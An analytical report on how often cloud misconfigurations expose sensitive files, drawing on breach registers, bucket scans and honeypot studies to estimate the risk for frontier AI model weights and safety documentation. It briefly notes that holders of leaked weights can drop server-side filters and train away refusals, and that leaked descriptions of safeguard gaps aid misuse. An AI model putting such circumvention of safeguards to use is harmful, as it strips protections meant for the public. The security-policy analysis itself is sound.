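# How often misconfiguration exposes sensitive files, and what that implies for frontier AI model weights

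## What accidental exposure of model weights means

A misconfiguration is a setting that gives more access to a file or system than its owner intended. It is one of the common ways that private data becomes public. Someone might leave a storage folder open to the internet, publish the wrong directory, or paste a password into code that anyone can read, and outsiders can then get the data without breaking in. Security companies and researchers have counted such errors for years, mostly in organisations that hold personal records, and their counts give some idea of how often people make them.

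The same errors could matter far more for some of the files that AI developers hold. The most valuable of these are the weights of closed frontier models, meaning models that are among the most capable of their time and whose developers keep the weights private. There is no public record of such weights leaking through a misconfiguration, so any estimate of the risk has to rely on related cases, such as open cloud storage and leaked passwords. How well those cases apply depends on what leaks, how large it is, and what counts as a leak.

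### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. A language model converts text into numbers and multiplies them, layer after layer, by its weights to produce a score for each possible next word. The money spent on training goes toward producing the weights. The program that does the multiplying is short, and much of it is public knowledge.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, for running such a model. Someone who holds the weights pays only to run the model. They also need its architecture, the plan of how the layers fit together, but RAND notes that the structure of the weights may reveal it.

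A developer can correct a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI, for example, restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People download that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot undo the release. Removing a file from its host makes it harder to find, but nobody can reliably stop people who already have copies from using and sharing them. Users re-uploaded Microsoft's WizardLM-2, for instance, after its makers withdrew it.

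Casper and colleagues write about models that developers release on purpose, but their argument depends on who has the weights, so it also applies to a leaked file. Whoever runs the model can leave out the filters that screen questions and answers on the developer's servers, and can use further training to remove the refusals the developer trained in. A leaked closed model may even be worse than one released on purpose, since its developer had reason to rely on those filters and no reason to prepare the weights for public release.

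### How large the files are

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at two bytes each come to 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Downloading that file takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (one billion bits) per second, and under half an hour at 10 gigabits per second.

Two bytes per parameter is a convention, and many developers now use less. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026) lists the sizes of the official files for four models with published weights. Dividing each model's size by its parameter count gives the actual bytes per parameter, and the download times use the same arithmetic as above.

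| Model | Parameters | File size | Bytes per parameter | Download at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 0.56 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 0.53 | 2.0 hours |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 756 GB | 1.00 | 1.7 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 167 GB | 0.59 | 22 minutes |

Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fills little more than a quarter of that because its developer stores many of the parameters in about four bits each. Estimates based only on parameter count can therefore overstate how long it takes to copy a model's weights.

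Running the model is harder than downloading its weights. Yuan and colleagues spread each model over 32 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Kimi K3 then takes up 48.75 gigabytes on each chip, before any working memory. Few private individuals own such a cluster, which limits who can use a copy immediately, but anyone who has a copy can still pass it on.

The size of frontier models offers some protection. RAND expected it to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, for example through an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack. Weights also compress less well than text, so a thief gains little by compressing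 them first.

But the limit protects only the copies behind it. RAND's list of routes to the weights includes incorrect configuration and additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. An engineer might put such a copy in a bucket, a named container for files in a cloud storage service, and cloud storage is designed to deliver large files quickly to anyone with permission. If the permission is wrong, an outsider could download 2 terabytes without much difficulty.

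### From a wrong setting to a copy that spreads

A wrong setting becomes a lasting leak only if several other things follow. An outsider has to find the file and copy it, and the copy has to spread. The probability of the whole chain is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(leak) = P(open) × P(found | open) × P(copied | found) × P(spread | copied)

Multiplying invented values of 1 in 100, 1 in 2, 1 in 5 and 1 in 2 gives a leak frequency of 1 in 2,000. Using the frequency of wrong settings, 1 in 100, as the frequency of leaks would overstate it by a factor of 20.

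Finding an open file takes little skill. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the RAND report on weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts which adversaries could use which methods of attack. The experts rated misconfigurations as exploitable even by the weakest class, roughly one person with some professional experience, several days and $1,000. They were judging attacks aimed at technical know-how rather than weights, but the first step is the same for any file in an open bucket.

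The consequences of accidentally exposing model weights depend largely on who finds them first. Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* (2024), a chapter in the telecoms company's annual study of security failures, describes security researchers who search for unprotected systems and suggests that criminals may now use the same tools. If a researcher finds the exposed storage bucket first and reports it to its owner, the weights will usually spread no further.

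Someone who finds exposed weights is likely to have enough time to copy them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at the cloud accounts of outside suppliers and found that it took almost eight months for half of the weak passwords and permission misconfigurations to disappear. Owners presumably fix a file open to the whole internet sooner than these broader faults, but 2 terabytes can be copied in one night at 1 gigabit per second.

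Exposed weights can cause harm even if the leak never becomes public. A government or criminal group could secretly copy a frontier model and use it for years without the case appearing on any public list of leaks.

### Where exposure ends and theft begins

Accidental exposure means that an error makes a file reachable by outsiders, whether or not anyone copies it. Theft means that someone inside or outside the organisation deliberately takes a file they are not entitled to. One event can be both, because exposure is a condition of the file and theft is something a person does. Three hypothetical cases test this distinction.

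If a developer leaves a storage bucket containing model weights open to the public for a month and nobody accesses it, the weights have been accidentally exposed but not stolen. Verizon would not call this a breach, which it defines as "confirmed disclosure—not just potential exposure" of data to an unauthorised party. A register of breaches therefore omits these near misses, which are what anyone estimating the rate of exposure, the first step of the chain, most needs to count. The developer also needs complete access logs to know that nobody accessed the bucket.

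If a criminal finds the same bucket and downloads everything, the case involves both an error and a theft, which makes it hard to classify. Verizon sorts its cases with VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines hacking as intentional unauthorised access "by circumventing or thwarting logical security mechanisms", and an open bucket has no such mechanism. Yet Verizon suggested in 2024 that such cases may end up under hacking, and offered this as one possible reason why recorded misconfigurations had fallen for three years. VERIS allows several actions per incident, so a recorder could enter both misconfiguration and hacking. A study of settings should count the case as an exposure, because a correct setting would have prevented it.

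In the third case, a partner receives the file legitimately and passes it on. No setting failed, so this is not accidental exposure. VERIS has a separate category for it, misuse, which covers insiders and partners who use what the organisation entrusted to them in ways it did not intend, with or without malice. "Theft" is an imperfect word here, since the partner was entitled to have the file, but the case still counts as theft because the partner deliberately gave the file to people who were not entitled to it.

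Something close to accidental exposure has already happened. In early 2024 a strong language model called miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed the model was his company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The file was a quantised version, which uses fewer bits per parameter. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mensch as saying that Mistral had distributed this older model "quite openly". RAND's 2024 report counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and arguably a second, citing press reports on Mistral's model and on one from Meta. The Mistral case is evidence about the risk from trusted recipients,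 but hardly any about the risk from misconfigured settings.

The VERIS definition of error includes misconfiguration but excludes anything done "intentionally or by default" that later proves unwise. If an engineer uploads a file, without checking the setting, to a tool that publishes everything by default, this may not be an error on a strict reading of VERIS. It is still a misconfiguration in the sense given at the start, because the file became more accessible than its owner intended.

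### What a base rate needs

A base rate is how often an event happens in a comparable group, relative to the number of opportunities and the length of the period. If 3 of 1,000 storage buckets are opened to the public by mistake over two years, the rate is 3 ÷ (1,000 × 2), or 0.0015 per bucket per year. For frontier developers, a convenient unit is the lab-year, which is one developer operating for one year. Five developers operating for four years make 20 lab-years.

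The number of opportunities for exposure is the figure most often missing. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from October 2024 to November 2025. It does not count the organisations that had no breach, so readers can calculate what share of the breaches involved an error but not the chance that a given company will make one.

Trends in such data also need careful interpretation. Verizon counted about five times as many breaches involving an error in its 2024 edition as in the previous one. It said people might have become more careless, but it also pointed to new organisations contributing data.

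Nearly every count of exposures misses events that nobody discovers or discloses. RAND warned that publicly known attacks are only a subset of the real ones, and Verizon writes of a "culture of secrecy" around incidents. Disclosure also depends on the law. Healthcare and public administration topped Verizon's 2024 list of errors, which Verizon attributed to reporting requirements, and 94% of the error breaches in that edition involved personal data. The rules that require a hospital to report exposed patient records would not, by themselves, bring exposed model weights to light.

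The other bias comes from files that are public on purpose. Organisations keep website images, open datasets and software downloads in open buckets, and developers publish model weights. A scan that counts every readable file as a mistake will overcount accidental exposures, perhaps by a lot, unless someone checks what the files are and whether the owner meant to share them.

Hidden exposures make the measured rate too low, and files made public on purpose make it too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, because the first depends on law, logging and chance, while the second depends on how carefully researchers inspect scan results.

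### Dangerous documentation

Developers also hold dangerous documentation, meaning internal text whose release could help someone cause harm, such as detailed results of tests for hazardous capabilities or descriptions of how a model's safeguards work. It belongs in the same inquiry as weights because the same companies hold it and the same kinds of error expose it, though its odds of exposure are probably higher.

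Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Hazard-test results are not quite the same kind of material, but much of their analysis still applies. They observe that valuable know-how often lacks a natural "size defense". A hazard-test report lacks one too. Two hundred pages of plain text take up roughly half a megabyte, which a 1-gigabit connection can transfer in about 4 milliseconds. A 10-gigabyte egress limit, which would stop any model in the table above, would let through about 20,000 such reports.

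Text also gets copied widely inside a company. Weights can stay on a few secured servers, and most people who use a model never need to read the file. Know-how, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it, sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of staff who work with it. A safety report goes through drafts, reviewers and meetings, and each may leave another copy with its own permissions. Some copies leave the company in the course of ordinary work. Verizon's 2026 report found that 3.2% of the policy violations detected by data-loss monitoring involved research and technical documentation going to unauthorised AI services.

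Documents also pass through software built to show text to readers, such as blog systems, documentation sites and shared workspaces, whereas the weights of a closed model have no reason to be there. Some of these systems publish what they receive unless the user says otherwise. Developers publish safety reports on their models, so a public summary and the confidential results behind it may sit in the same system, with only a checkbox keeping the results private.

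What an outsider gains also depends on what leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a weights file can use it at once, while a stolen technique is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Dangerous documentation can be more immediately useful than a technique. A description of a gap in a model's safeguards could help anyone with an ordinary account on the developer's service, even without the weights or a cluster of accelerators. The developer can close that gap once it learns of the leak, but it can do much less about a test report that explains how to carry out a hazardous task, because the explanation stays useful whatever happens to the model.

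## Error and theft in breach records

Breach registers help show how often data escapes by error and how often by theft. The best known is Verizon's annual study. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts "miscellaneous errors" at 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. The counts behind those percentages show a different pattern, and changes in who sends Verizon data probably explain much of the fall in the percentages.

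### How Verizon collects its cases

Almost a hundred organisations contribute to the study, including law enforcement, forensic firms, law firms, cyber insurers and industry sharing groups. Verizon adds cases from its own investigators and incidents that victims or the press have made public. Some contributors record their cases directly in VERIS, the shared vocabulary for incidents, and Verizon converts the rest. Contributors leave out anything that would identify the victim.

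A case must pass a quality filter, which normally requires at least seven details, such as the type of attacker or the kind of data lost, though Verizon makes exceptions for confirmed breaches. The case must also fall within the collection year, which for the 2026 edition ran from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. The report's introduction loosely gives this period as October 2024 to November 2025.

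Verizon calls its breach data a "sample of convenience". The reported margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for types of breach that no data contributor sees.

### Rarer, or outnumbered?

The counts in the full reports provide a check on the falling percentages. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) counts 2,671 error breaches among 10,626. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025) gives 12,195 breaches and an error share of 12%, or about 1,460 error breaches. The full 2026 report counts 1,750 among 22,625.

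| Edition | All breaches | Error share | Error breaches | All other breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 25% | 2,671 | 7,955 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 12% | about 1,460 | about 10,730 |
| 2026 | 22,625 | 8% | 1,750 | 20,875 |

The two falls in errors' share have different causes. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the number of error breaches fell by about 45%, while other breaches grew by a third. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, error breaches rose by about a fifth, and their share shrank only because other breaches nearly doubled. If other breaches had stayed at their 2025 level, the 1,750 error breaches in the 2026 edition would have made up 14% of the total, a larger share than the year before.

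Much of that doubling may come from better collection. Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware groups and on large extortion and espionage campaigns. Ransomware rose from 44% to 48% of breaches, or from roughly 5,400 cases to 10,900, which accounts for more than half of the dataset's growth. Ransomware groups often publicly name their victims to press them to pay, whereas someone who sends data to the wrong recipient has no reason to publicize the mistake. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because samples of it are so plentiful.

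The earlier drop is harder to explain, but it followed a fivefold jump in error breaches in the 2024 edition, which implies that the 2023 edition had only about 500. Verizon had just added several contributors that receive legally required breach notifications. It wrote that the increase confirmed its suspicion that errors are more common than news coverage and incident-response work suggest. It seems unlikely that office workers became five times as careless in one year and then reversed much of that change the next. A change in contributors could explain both the rise and the drop, but the published figures can't confirm this.

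The categories have also changed. In 2024 lost and stolen devices formed a separate pattern, with 181 breaches. The 2026 edition has no such pattern and lists loss among the errors. Its 1,750 error cases therefore seem to cover a slightly wider range of mishaps than the 2,671 in 2024, so the fall since then is, if anything, a little steeper than the table shows.

### Mostly letters and emails to the wrong person

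Misdelivery, or sending data to the wrong recipient, accounted for 61% of error breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's report. Misconfiguration accounted for 13% and loss for 11%. Publishing errors, in which someone puts private data on a public-facing server, were slightly less common. Verizon uses "misconfiguration" more narrowly than usual, to mean putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls.

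Verizon knew the kind of error in 1,719 cases. Applying the percentages to that number gives roughly 1,050 misdeliveries, 220 misconfigurations and 190 losses. Misconfigurations and publishing errors are the kinds closest to an accidental exposure of model weights. Publishing errors were less common than losses, so misconfigurations and publishing errors together can't exceed about 410 cases, or 24% of these errors. Those 410 cases would be less than 2% of all the breaches in the edition, and misconfigurations alone are about 1%.

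Misdelivery could still expose model weights. A 2-terabyte file is too large to attach to an email, but an engineer could send a download link to the wrong address. The risk then depends on whether the link works for anyone who has it.

Counting by breach also treats a misaddressed letter as equal to an open database. Verizon considers misconfiguration arguably the most worrying of the three main errors, since one unsecured cloud database can expose terabytes of personal data. In the 2024 edition, end-users made 87% of the errors and system administrators 11%, which Verizon linked to the rise in misdelivery, since anyone can send an email. Misconfiguring a server takes an administrator, so administrators' errors matter more for model weights.

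Weak evidence suggests that misconfiguration has become less common. It made up about 10% of errors in the 2024 edition, or roughly 260 cases, so the number fell slightly while the dataset doubled. Verizon's main explanation for the three-year decline before that was that more systems now arrive with safe settings. It also suggested that researchers might be spending less time looking for open systems, which could lower the count even if just as many were exposed.

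Even Verizon's count of incidents, which is wider than its count of breaches, includes few near misses from error. Verizon lists 1,757 error incidents in the 2026 edition, and all but seven were confirmed breaches. By comparison, nearly three in ten incidents of all types had no confirmed disclosure. Scans of cloud storage are a better source for how often people leave folders open.

### Where the recorded errors come from

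Errors made up 14% of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, down from 19% a year earlier. The region had about a quarter of all breaches in the 2026 edition but nearly half of the errors, about 850. Misconfiguration also made up a larger share of errors there, at 17%, which implies that the region had about 145 of the roughly 220 misconfiguration breaches in the dataset.

In Asia and the Pacific, by contrast, Verizon attributes only 1% of 2,855 breaches to insiders. It classes everyone who makes an error as an insider, so errors can hardly exceed 1% there either. The insider share is also 1% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Employees in Singapore or São Paulo presumably misaddress emails about as often as employees in Paris. Verizon says its view of a region depends on disclosure laws, its own datasets and where its contributors do business, and any of these could produce such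 a gap.

Verizon counts 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses and attributes 100% of them to outsiders. Even allowing for rounding, only a few dozen of these could be errors. Smaller companies surely make more mistakes than that. Verizon did not know the victim's size in about two-thirds of all breaches, and most of the recorded errors must be among those cases.

Public administration had the largest group of breaches caused by error, about 750, or more than 40% of all those in the edition. Errors caused 31% of the sector's 2,410 breaches. Verizon warns that these figures come from a small number of contributors with detailed records, and that governments often have to report more kinds of incident than private companies do. Misdeliveries made up 88% of the errors and the next most common kind only 4%, so misconfiguration can't have caused more than about 30 of these breaches.

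Errors have been among healthcare's three most common patterns in every edition since 2014. The 2026 edition identifies the kind of error in 186 of the sector's 1,438 breaches, or 13%, most often misdelivery, loss or misconfiguration. Hospitals work under strict notification rules, so the number is weak evidence of whether they are more careless than other employers.

The companies in Verizon's study most like AI developers are probably those in the information sector, which includes software publishers. Insiders were involved in 11% of the sector's 1,099 breaches. Some of those insiders acted deliberately, so the share caused by error must be lower. The figure is a share of known breaches, so it doesn't show how likely a software company is to expose something in a given year.

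### When the law requires a report

A register of legally required reports shows a very different balance. Organisations in the United Kingdom must report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The duty covers accidental disclosure as well as attacks. According to Slaughter and May's *You've been warned* (2025), around 75% of the breaches reported to the ICO in the first quarter of 2025 were "non-cyber".

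Non-cyber is a broader category than error. *Paper data breaches in UK hit 11,141 over five years* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an analysis of ICO records by Officeology, a document management company. The analysis covers lost, stolen or improperly discarded paperwork, all of which the ICO classes as non-cyber. The theft of a folder of medical notes would therefore count towards the 75%. Conversely, a cloud database left open might count as cyber even if nobody attacked it.

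The law firm Pinsent Masons found that misdirected communications, such as emails to the wrong person, caused 10% of the cyber incidents it handled in 2024. A law firm's caseload should lean toward serious incidents, because clients are unlikely to hire outside lawyers for every misaddressed email.

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* reports that the study attributed 51% of the breaches to malicious attacks, 26% to human error and 23% to IT failure.

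| Record | How a case enters | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, first quarter of 2025 | The organisation has a legal duty to report | Non-cyber breaches of personal data | about 75% |
| IBM, 2025 | Researchers study a breached organisation | Human error | 26% |
| Pinsent Masons, 2024 | A client brings the case to the firm | Misdirected communications | 10% |
| Verizon, 2026 | Contributors share it, or Verizon collects it | Miscellaneous errors | 8% |

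A little algebra shows how far the route into a register can change the result. The ratio of errors to attacks in a register equals the true ratio multiplied by a second one, the chance that an error gets recorded divided by the chance that an attack does:

recorded errors ÷ recorded attacks = (true errors ÷ true attacks) × (chance of recording an error ÷ chance of recording an attack)

Suppose errors and attacks are equally common, but an attack is 12 times as likely to enter the register. The register will then contain one error for every 12 attacks, so errors will make up 7.7% of entries, almost exactly Verizon's share for 2026. The ICO's figure corresponds to three non-cyber breaches for every cyber breach, a ratio about 36 times Verizon's. Differences in definition, country and type of data must explain part of the gap, but it is too wide to treat 8% as the true share of error in data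 loss.

It would also be wrong to replace 8% with 75%. The ICO's register covers personal data, and 98% of the error breaches in the 2026 edition of Verizon's report exposed it. Rules on reporting lost personal data will rarely apply to model weights, so any official record of lost weights has to come from laws written for frontier AI.

### What frontier AI laws will add

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. An accidental upload could well breach such a framework.

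The duty to report is much narrower. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out), counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the act as signed, a developer whose weights are stolen or published by mistake does not have to report it if nobody is hurt.

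New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, listed "inadvertent release" of a frontier model's weights alongside theft and unauthorised access. Developers had to report such an event within 72 hours if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Of the three regimes, only this one explicitly included accidental release in its reporting duty. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, while keeping the 72-hour deadline. To the extent that New York also adopted California's definition of an incident, developers don't have to report a harmless accidental release there either.

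The European Union comes closest to covering accidents. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them adequately and to report serious incidents. The act's preamble lists "accidental model leakage" among the things that security should account for. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers who sign it can meet these duties. They commit to guard against unauthorised release as well as theft, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including exfiltration of its weights, within five days of becoming aware of it.

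Whether that covers a mistake depends on what happened to the file. If strangers downloaded weights from an open bucket, the developer would struggle to argue that no exfiltration took place. If the logs show that nobody accessed the file, the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. Verizon's data also lacks near misses of this kind.

Incident reports that developers do file may not become public. California exempts them from its public records law and plans to release only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Under the EU code, developers send reports to regulators, and there is no general duty to publish them. So for some time, anyone estimating how often developers expose weights by accident will have no official count to use.

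## Cloud storage open to the public

Researchers can search for open files without waiting for reports. Anyone on the internet can check with a cloud provider whether a bucket exists and whether the public can see inside it, and several teams have checked hundreds of thousands of buckets or more. Others have set up decoy buckets to measure how soon strangers find them. These studies provide evidence on the first three steps towards a lasting leak: exposure, discovery and copying.

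### How a bucket becomes public

Most of the research concerns S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which held more than 100 trillion files in 2021. Customers store files in buckets. They give each bucket a name that is unique across S3 and becomes part of its web address, such as mybucket.s3.amazonaws.com. That address is not behind a company firewall. In *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) point out that a wrong permission behind a firewall exposes a file only within the organisation, while the same mistake in cloud storage can expose it to the entire internet.

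New S3 buckets are private until someone opens them, either with an access control list or with a bucket policy. An access control list names the people or groups who may use a bucket or a single file. The group "AllUsers" means everyone, with or without an account. "AuthenticatedUsers" means anyone with an AWS account, though the name might suggest only the company's own staff. A bucket policy is a short file of rules, and one rule with a wildcard can cover thousands of files. An engineer who means to share one folder but puts the wildcard a level too high shares the whole bucket.

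The owner of a bucket can separately grant the rights to list its files, read them, overwrite them and change the permissions. In about a fifth of the listable buckets that Continella and colleagues found, none of the sampled files were readable. File names alone can still be revealing. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence contractor whose files were closed but whose bucket showed hundreds of document names, which disclosed a good deal about its operations. A careers start-up turned off listing after the researchers warned it, but anyone who knew a file's address could still access the file.

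A private bucket can still be exposed if its settings let anyone change its permissions. Cable and colleagues found 636 such buckets on AWS, about 5% of the private AWS buckets whose permission settings they could read. An intruder could open one, copy the contents and restore the old settings. They found none at Google or Alibaba, and they blame the complexity of Amazon's system, which had more than 100 separate permissions in 2021, compared with Google's 14. Alibaba offered only three settings for a bucket: private, readable by all, and readable and writable by all.

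A link can also expose the files in a private bucket. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data this way.

### Guessing the names of 2.1 million buckets

Bucket names run from 3 to 64 characters, which allows about 10^101 possibilities, and providers publish no directory. Cable and colleagues therefore started from real bucket names. Looking up a bucket's address reveals its name, and security companies keep records of such lookups, known as passive DNS. The researchers took 2.2 million candidate names from three collections of these records, and more from the Bing search engine and code shared on GitHub.

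They then sent a request to each candidate address at AWS, Google Cloud and Alibaba. The reply code showed whether the bucket did not exist, existed but was private, or was open. Because this method counts private buckets too, they could calculate what share of the buckets they found were open. Breach registers lack the total needed for that calculation.

The researchers guessed the rest of the names. People name buckets in predictable ways, much as they choose passwords. 60% of the names contained a known word, and five patterns accounted for 60% of all names. The best of the five guessing programs split each known name into parts, such as a word, a hyphen and a number. It counted how often each part and each arrangement occurred, then assembled new names in the same proportions. Once its success rate had settled, about 1 guess in 40 matched a real bucket.

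The researchers report 2.1 million buckets in total, including 173,000 whose contents anyone could list. That is 8.2%, but the paper gives the share as 13% and doesn't explain the difference. The 2.1 million may count some buckets more than once, since the unique buckets reported for each stage of the search add up to about 1.32 million, and 173,000 is 13% of that.

Many public buckets are meant to be public, so the researchers also checked for sensitive content. They collected the names of up to 100,000 files in each public bucket and compared them with 60 patterns typical of private keys, database copies and other sensitive data. By this test, 10.6% of public buckets held sensitive files, including 14,400 private keys and 683,000 database copies. Because the test used only file names, it could count a slide presentation ending in ".key" as a cryptographic key, and it would miss a confidential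 report with an ordinary name.

The 10.6% may also be too high. The paper's counts by source add up to only about 9,900 buckets with sensitive files, even if buckets that appear under two sources are counted twice. That would be less than 6% of 173,000. A range of 6% to 11% seems fair.

### Why an earlier scan found less

Continella and colleagues scanned S3 in the first half of 2018. They tried 8.8 million candidate names, found 240,461 buckets and could list the files in 34,145 of them, or 14.2% (the paper's introduction gives 11.01%). The share of open buckets was no lower than in the later study, but sensitive material was much rarer. At most 559 of the 27,492 buckets with readable files, or about 2%, contained any.

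Cable and colleagues attribute the difference to bucket names. They rebuilt the earlier guessing program, ran it for a month and found that more than 99% of its successful guesses were three or four characters long. In the lookup records, 98% of real names were longer than four characters. Public buckets with sensitive files or dangerous permissions were also twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names. A program that finds only short names will therefore miss many buckets with these problems.

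The researchers' own figures support this. They found sensitive files in 1.3% of the public buckets discovered by the rebuilt program and about 3.5% of those from the largest collection of lookup records, using the same file test for both.

But the rebuilt program was not an exact copy, because the 2018 paper left out some settings and Cable and colleagues had to choose their own. In the original scan, short letter combinations produced fewer than 4% of the buckets found by guessing, while single dictionary words, often with a letter added or removed, produced 93%. Nearly half of all the buckets came from lookup records rather than guesses. So short names can't explain as much of the gap in the original study as in the reconstruction.

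A narrower test for sensitive files probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Continella and colleagues looked for nine file extensions, such as those of key files and password databases, while the later team used 60 patterns. Even so, the 2018 scan found only 2,825 database copies, while the later one found 683,000 in five times as many open buckets. A few buckets holding very large numbers of copies could account for much of that difference.

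### Counting from inside customers' accounts

Scans from outside should overstate the share of all buckets that are open, a bias that better guessing can't remove. A bucket that serves pictures to a website appears in lookup records every time someone visits the site, while an archive that a company reads twice a year may never appear. Buckets that serve websites are also much more likely to be public.

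Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 1.48% of S3 buckets were "effectively public" in September 2024. Datadog sells monitoring software, and it examined the settings of thousands of customers from inside their accounts.

| Study | Buckets examined | Share open |
|---|---|---|
| Continella and colleagues, 2018 | 240,461 on AWS | 14.2% |
| Cable and colleagues, 2021 | 2.1 million on AWS, Google Cloud and Alibaba | 8.2% from the counts, 13% as printed |
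| Datadog, 2024 | Customers' AWS buckets | 1.48% |
| Datadog, 2024 | Customers' containers on Microsoft's Azure cloud | 2.6% |

Datadog's figure has a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because companies that pay for monitoring are probably more careful than average. It is the better starting point for a frontier developer with a security team.

Other sources count open storage buckets without counting all buckets, so they show that open storage is plentiful but not what share of buckets is open. *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025) used an index of open buckets kept by GrayhatWarfare, a search engine for them. In January 2024 the index listed 453,296 open buckets across AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and a smaller provider, compared with 647,673 in July 2023 and 416,693 in September 2023. Part of the drop between July and September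 occurred because GrayhatWarfare removes entries on request, so it is weak evidence that owners were closing their buckets. SC Media UK's *Widespread Cloud Storage Bucket Misconfiguration Exposes 200B Files* reports that Cyble, a security company, counted 660,000 open buckets.

If 1.48% of buckets are public, as Datadog reports, and between 6% and 11% of those hold sensitive files, as in the Stratosphere results, then roughly 1 bucket in 600 to 1,100 exposes sensitive files. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two studies cover different customers and different years.

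It is also a snapshot, whereas a base rate needs a period of time. The two are connected:

share open at any moment = openings per bucket per year × average time open, in years

Suppose 1 bucket in 800 is wrongly open at any moment. If each stays open for six months, owners wrongly open 1 bucket in 400 each year. If each stays open for a week, the same 1 in 800 implies about 1 opening for every 15 buckets per year. The estimated rate therefore depends as much on how long exposures last as on the share of buckets that a scan finds open.

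None of these scans looked for model weights. El Yadmani and colleagues searched for passwords and keys and skipped every file above 100 megabytes, so a frontier model's weights could have been in one of those buckets without their noticing.

### Strangers at the decoys

*Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues, 2023) studied who looks for open buckets. It used 112 decoy buckets, set up on AWS in February 2022 and watched for six months. Anyone could read the files in them or add new ones. Each bucket held the same nine files, including mail folders, a login key and an invented client list with social security numbers.

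The buckets differed only in their names. Forty-eight were named after a company, university or government body, with a word such as "production" or "private" added. Others had names taken from popular bucket-scanning tools, common words or cryptocurrencies. Forty had random 16-character names, and the researchers published half of those names in places such as GitHub, Twitter and the hidden code of a web page.

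A stranger listed the contents of "walmartdownload" within 40 minutes. Over the six months, visitors from 6,567 internet addresses tried at least one operation on a bucket, and they strongly preferred some bucket names to others.

| Type of bucket name | Average number of visiting addresses per bucket |
|---|---|
| Company | 195 |
| University | 134 |
| Government body | 100 |
| Harmless word, such as "pictures" | 75 |
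| Sensitive word, such as "passport" | 44 |
| Cryptocurrency | 28 |
| Random, published online | 6 |
| Random, never published | 1 |

The visitors were evidently looking for particular organisations. A bucket named "teslaproduction" drew visitors from 467 addresses, slightly more than one named "612", even though a program guessing short names would reach "612" much sooner. Among the words added after a company's name, "production" attracted the most visitors and "hidden" hardly any, perhaps because few scanners have "hidden" on their lists.

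People found the buckets long before anyone copied files from them. The first successful download was on day 27, when someone took a mail backup from "tesladownload". On average, a bucket's first download came after 78 days. Strangers also uploaded files, beginning on day 10 with a note explaining how to make the bucket private. Some later uploads were malicious, including a program that would have given its author control of any machine that ran it.

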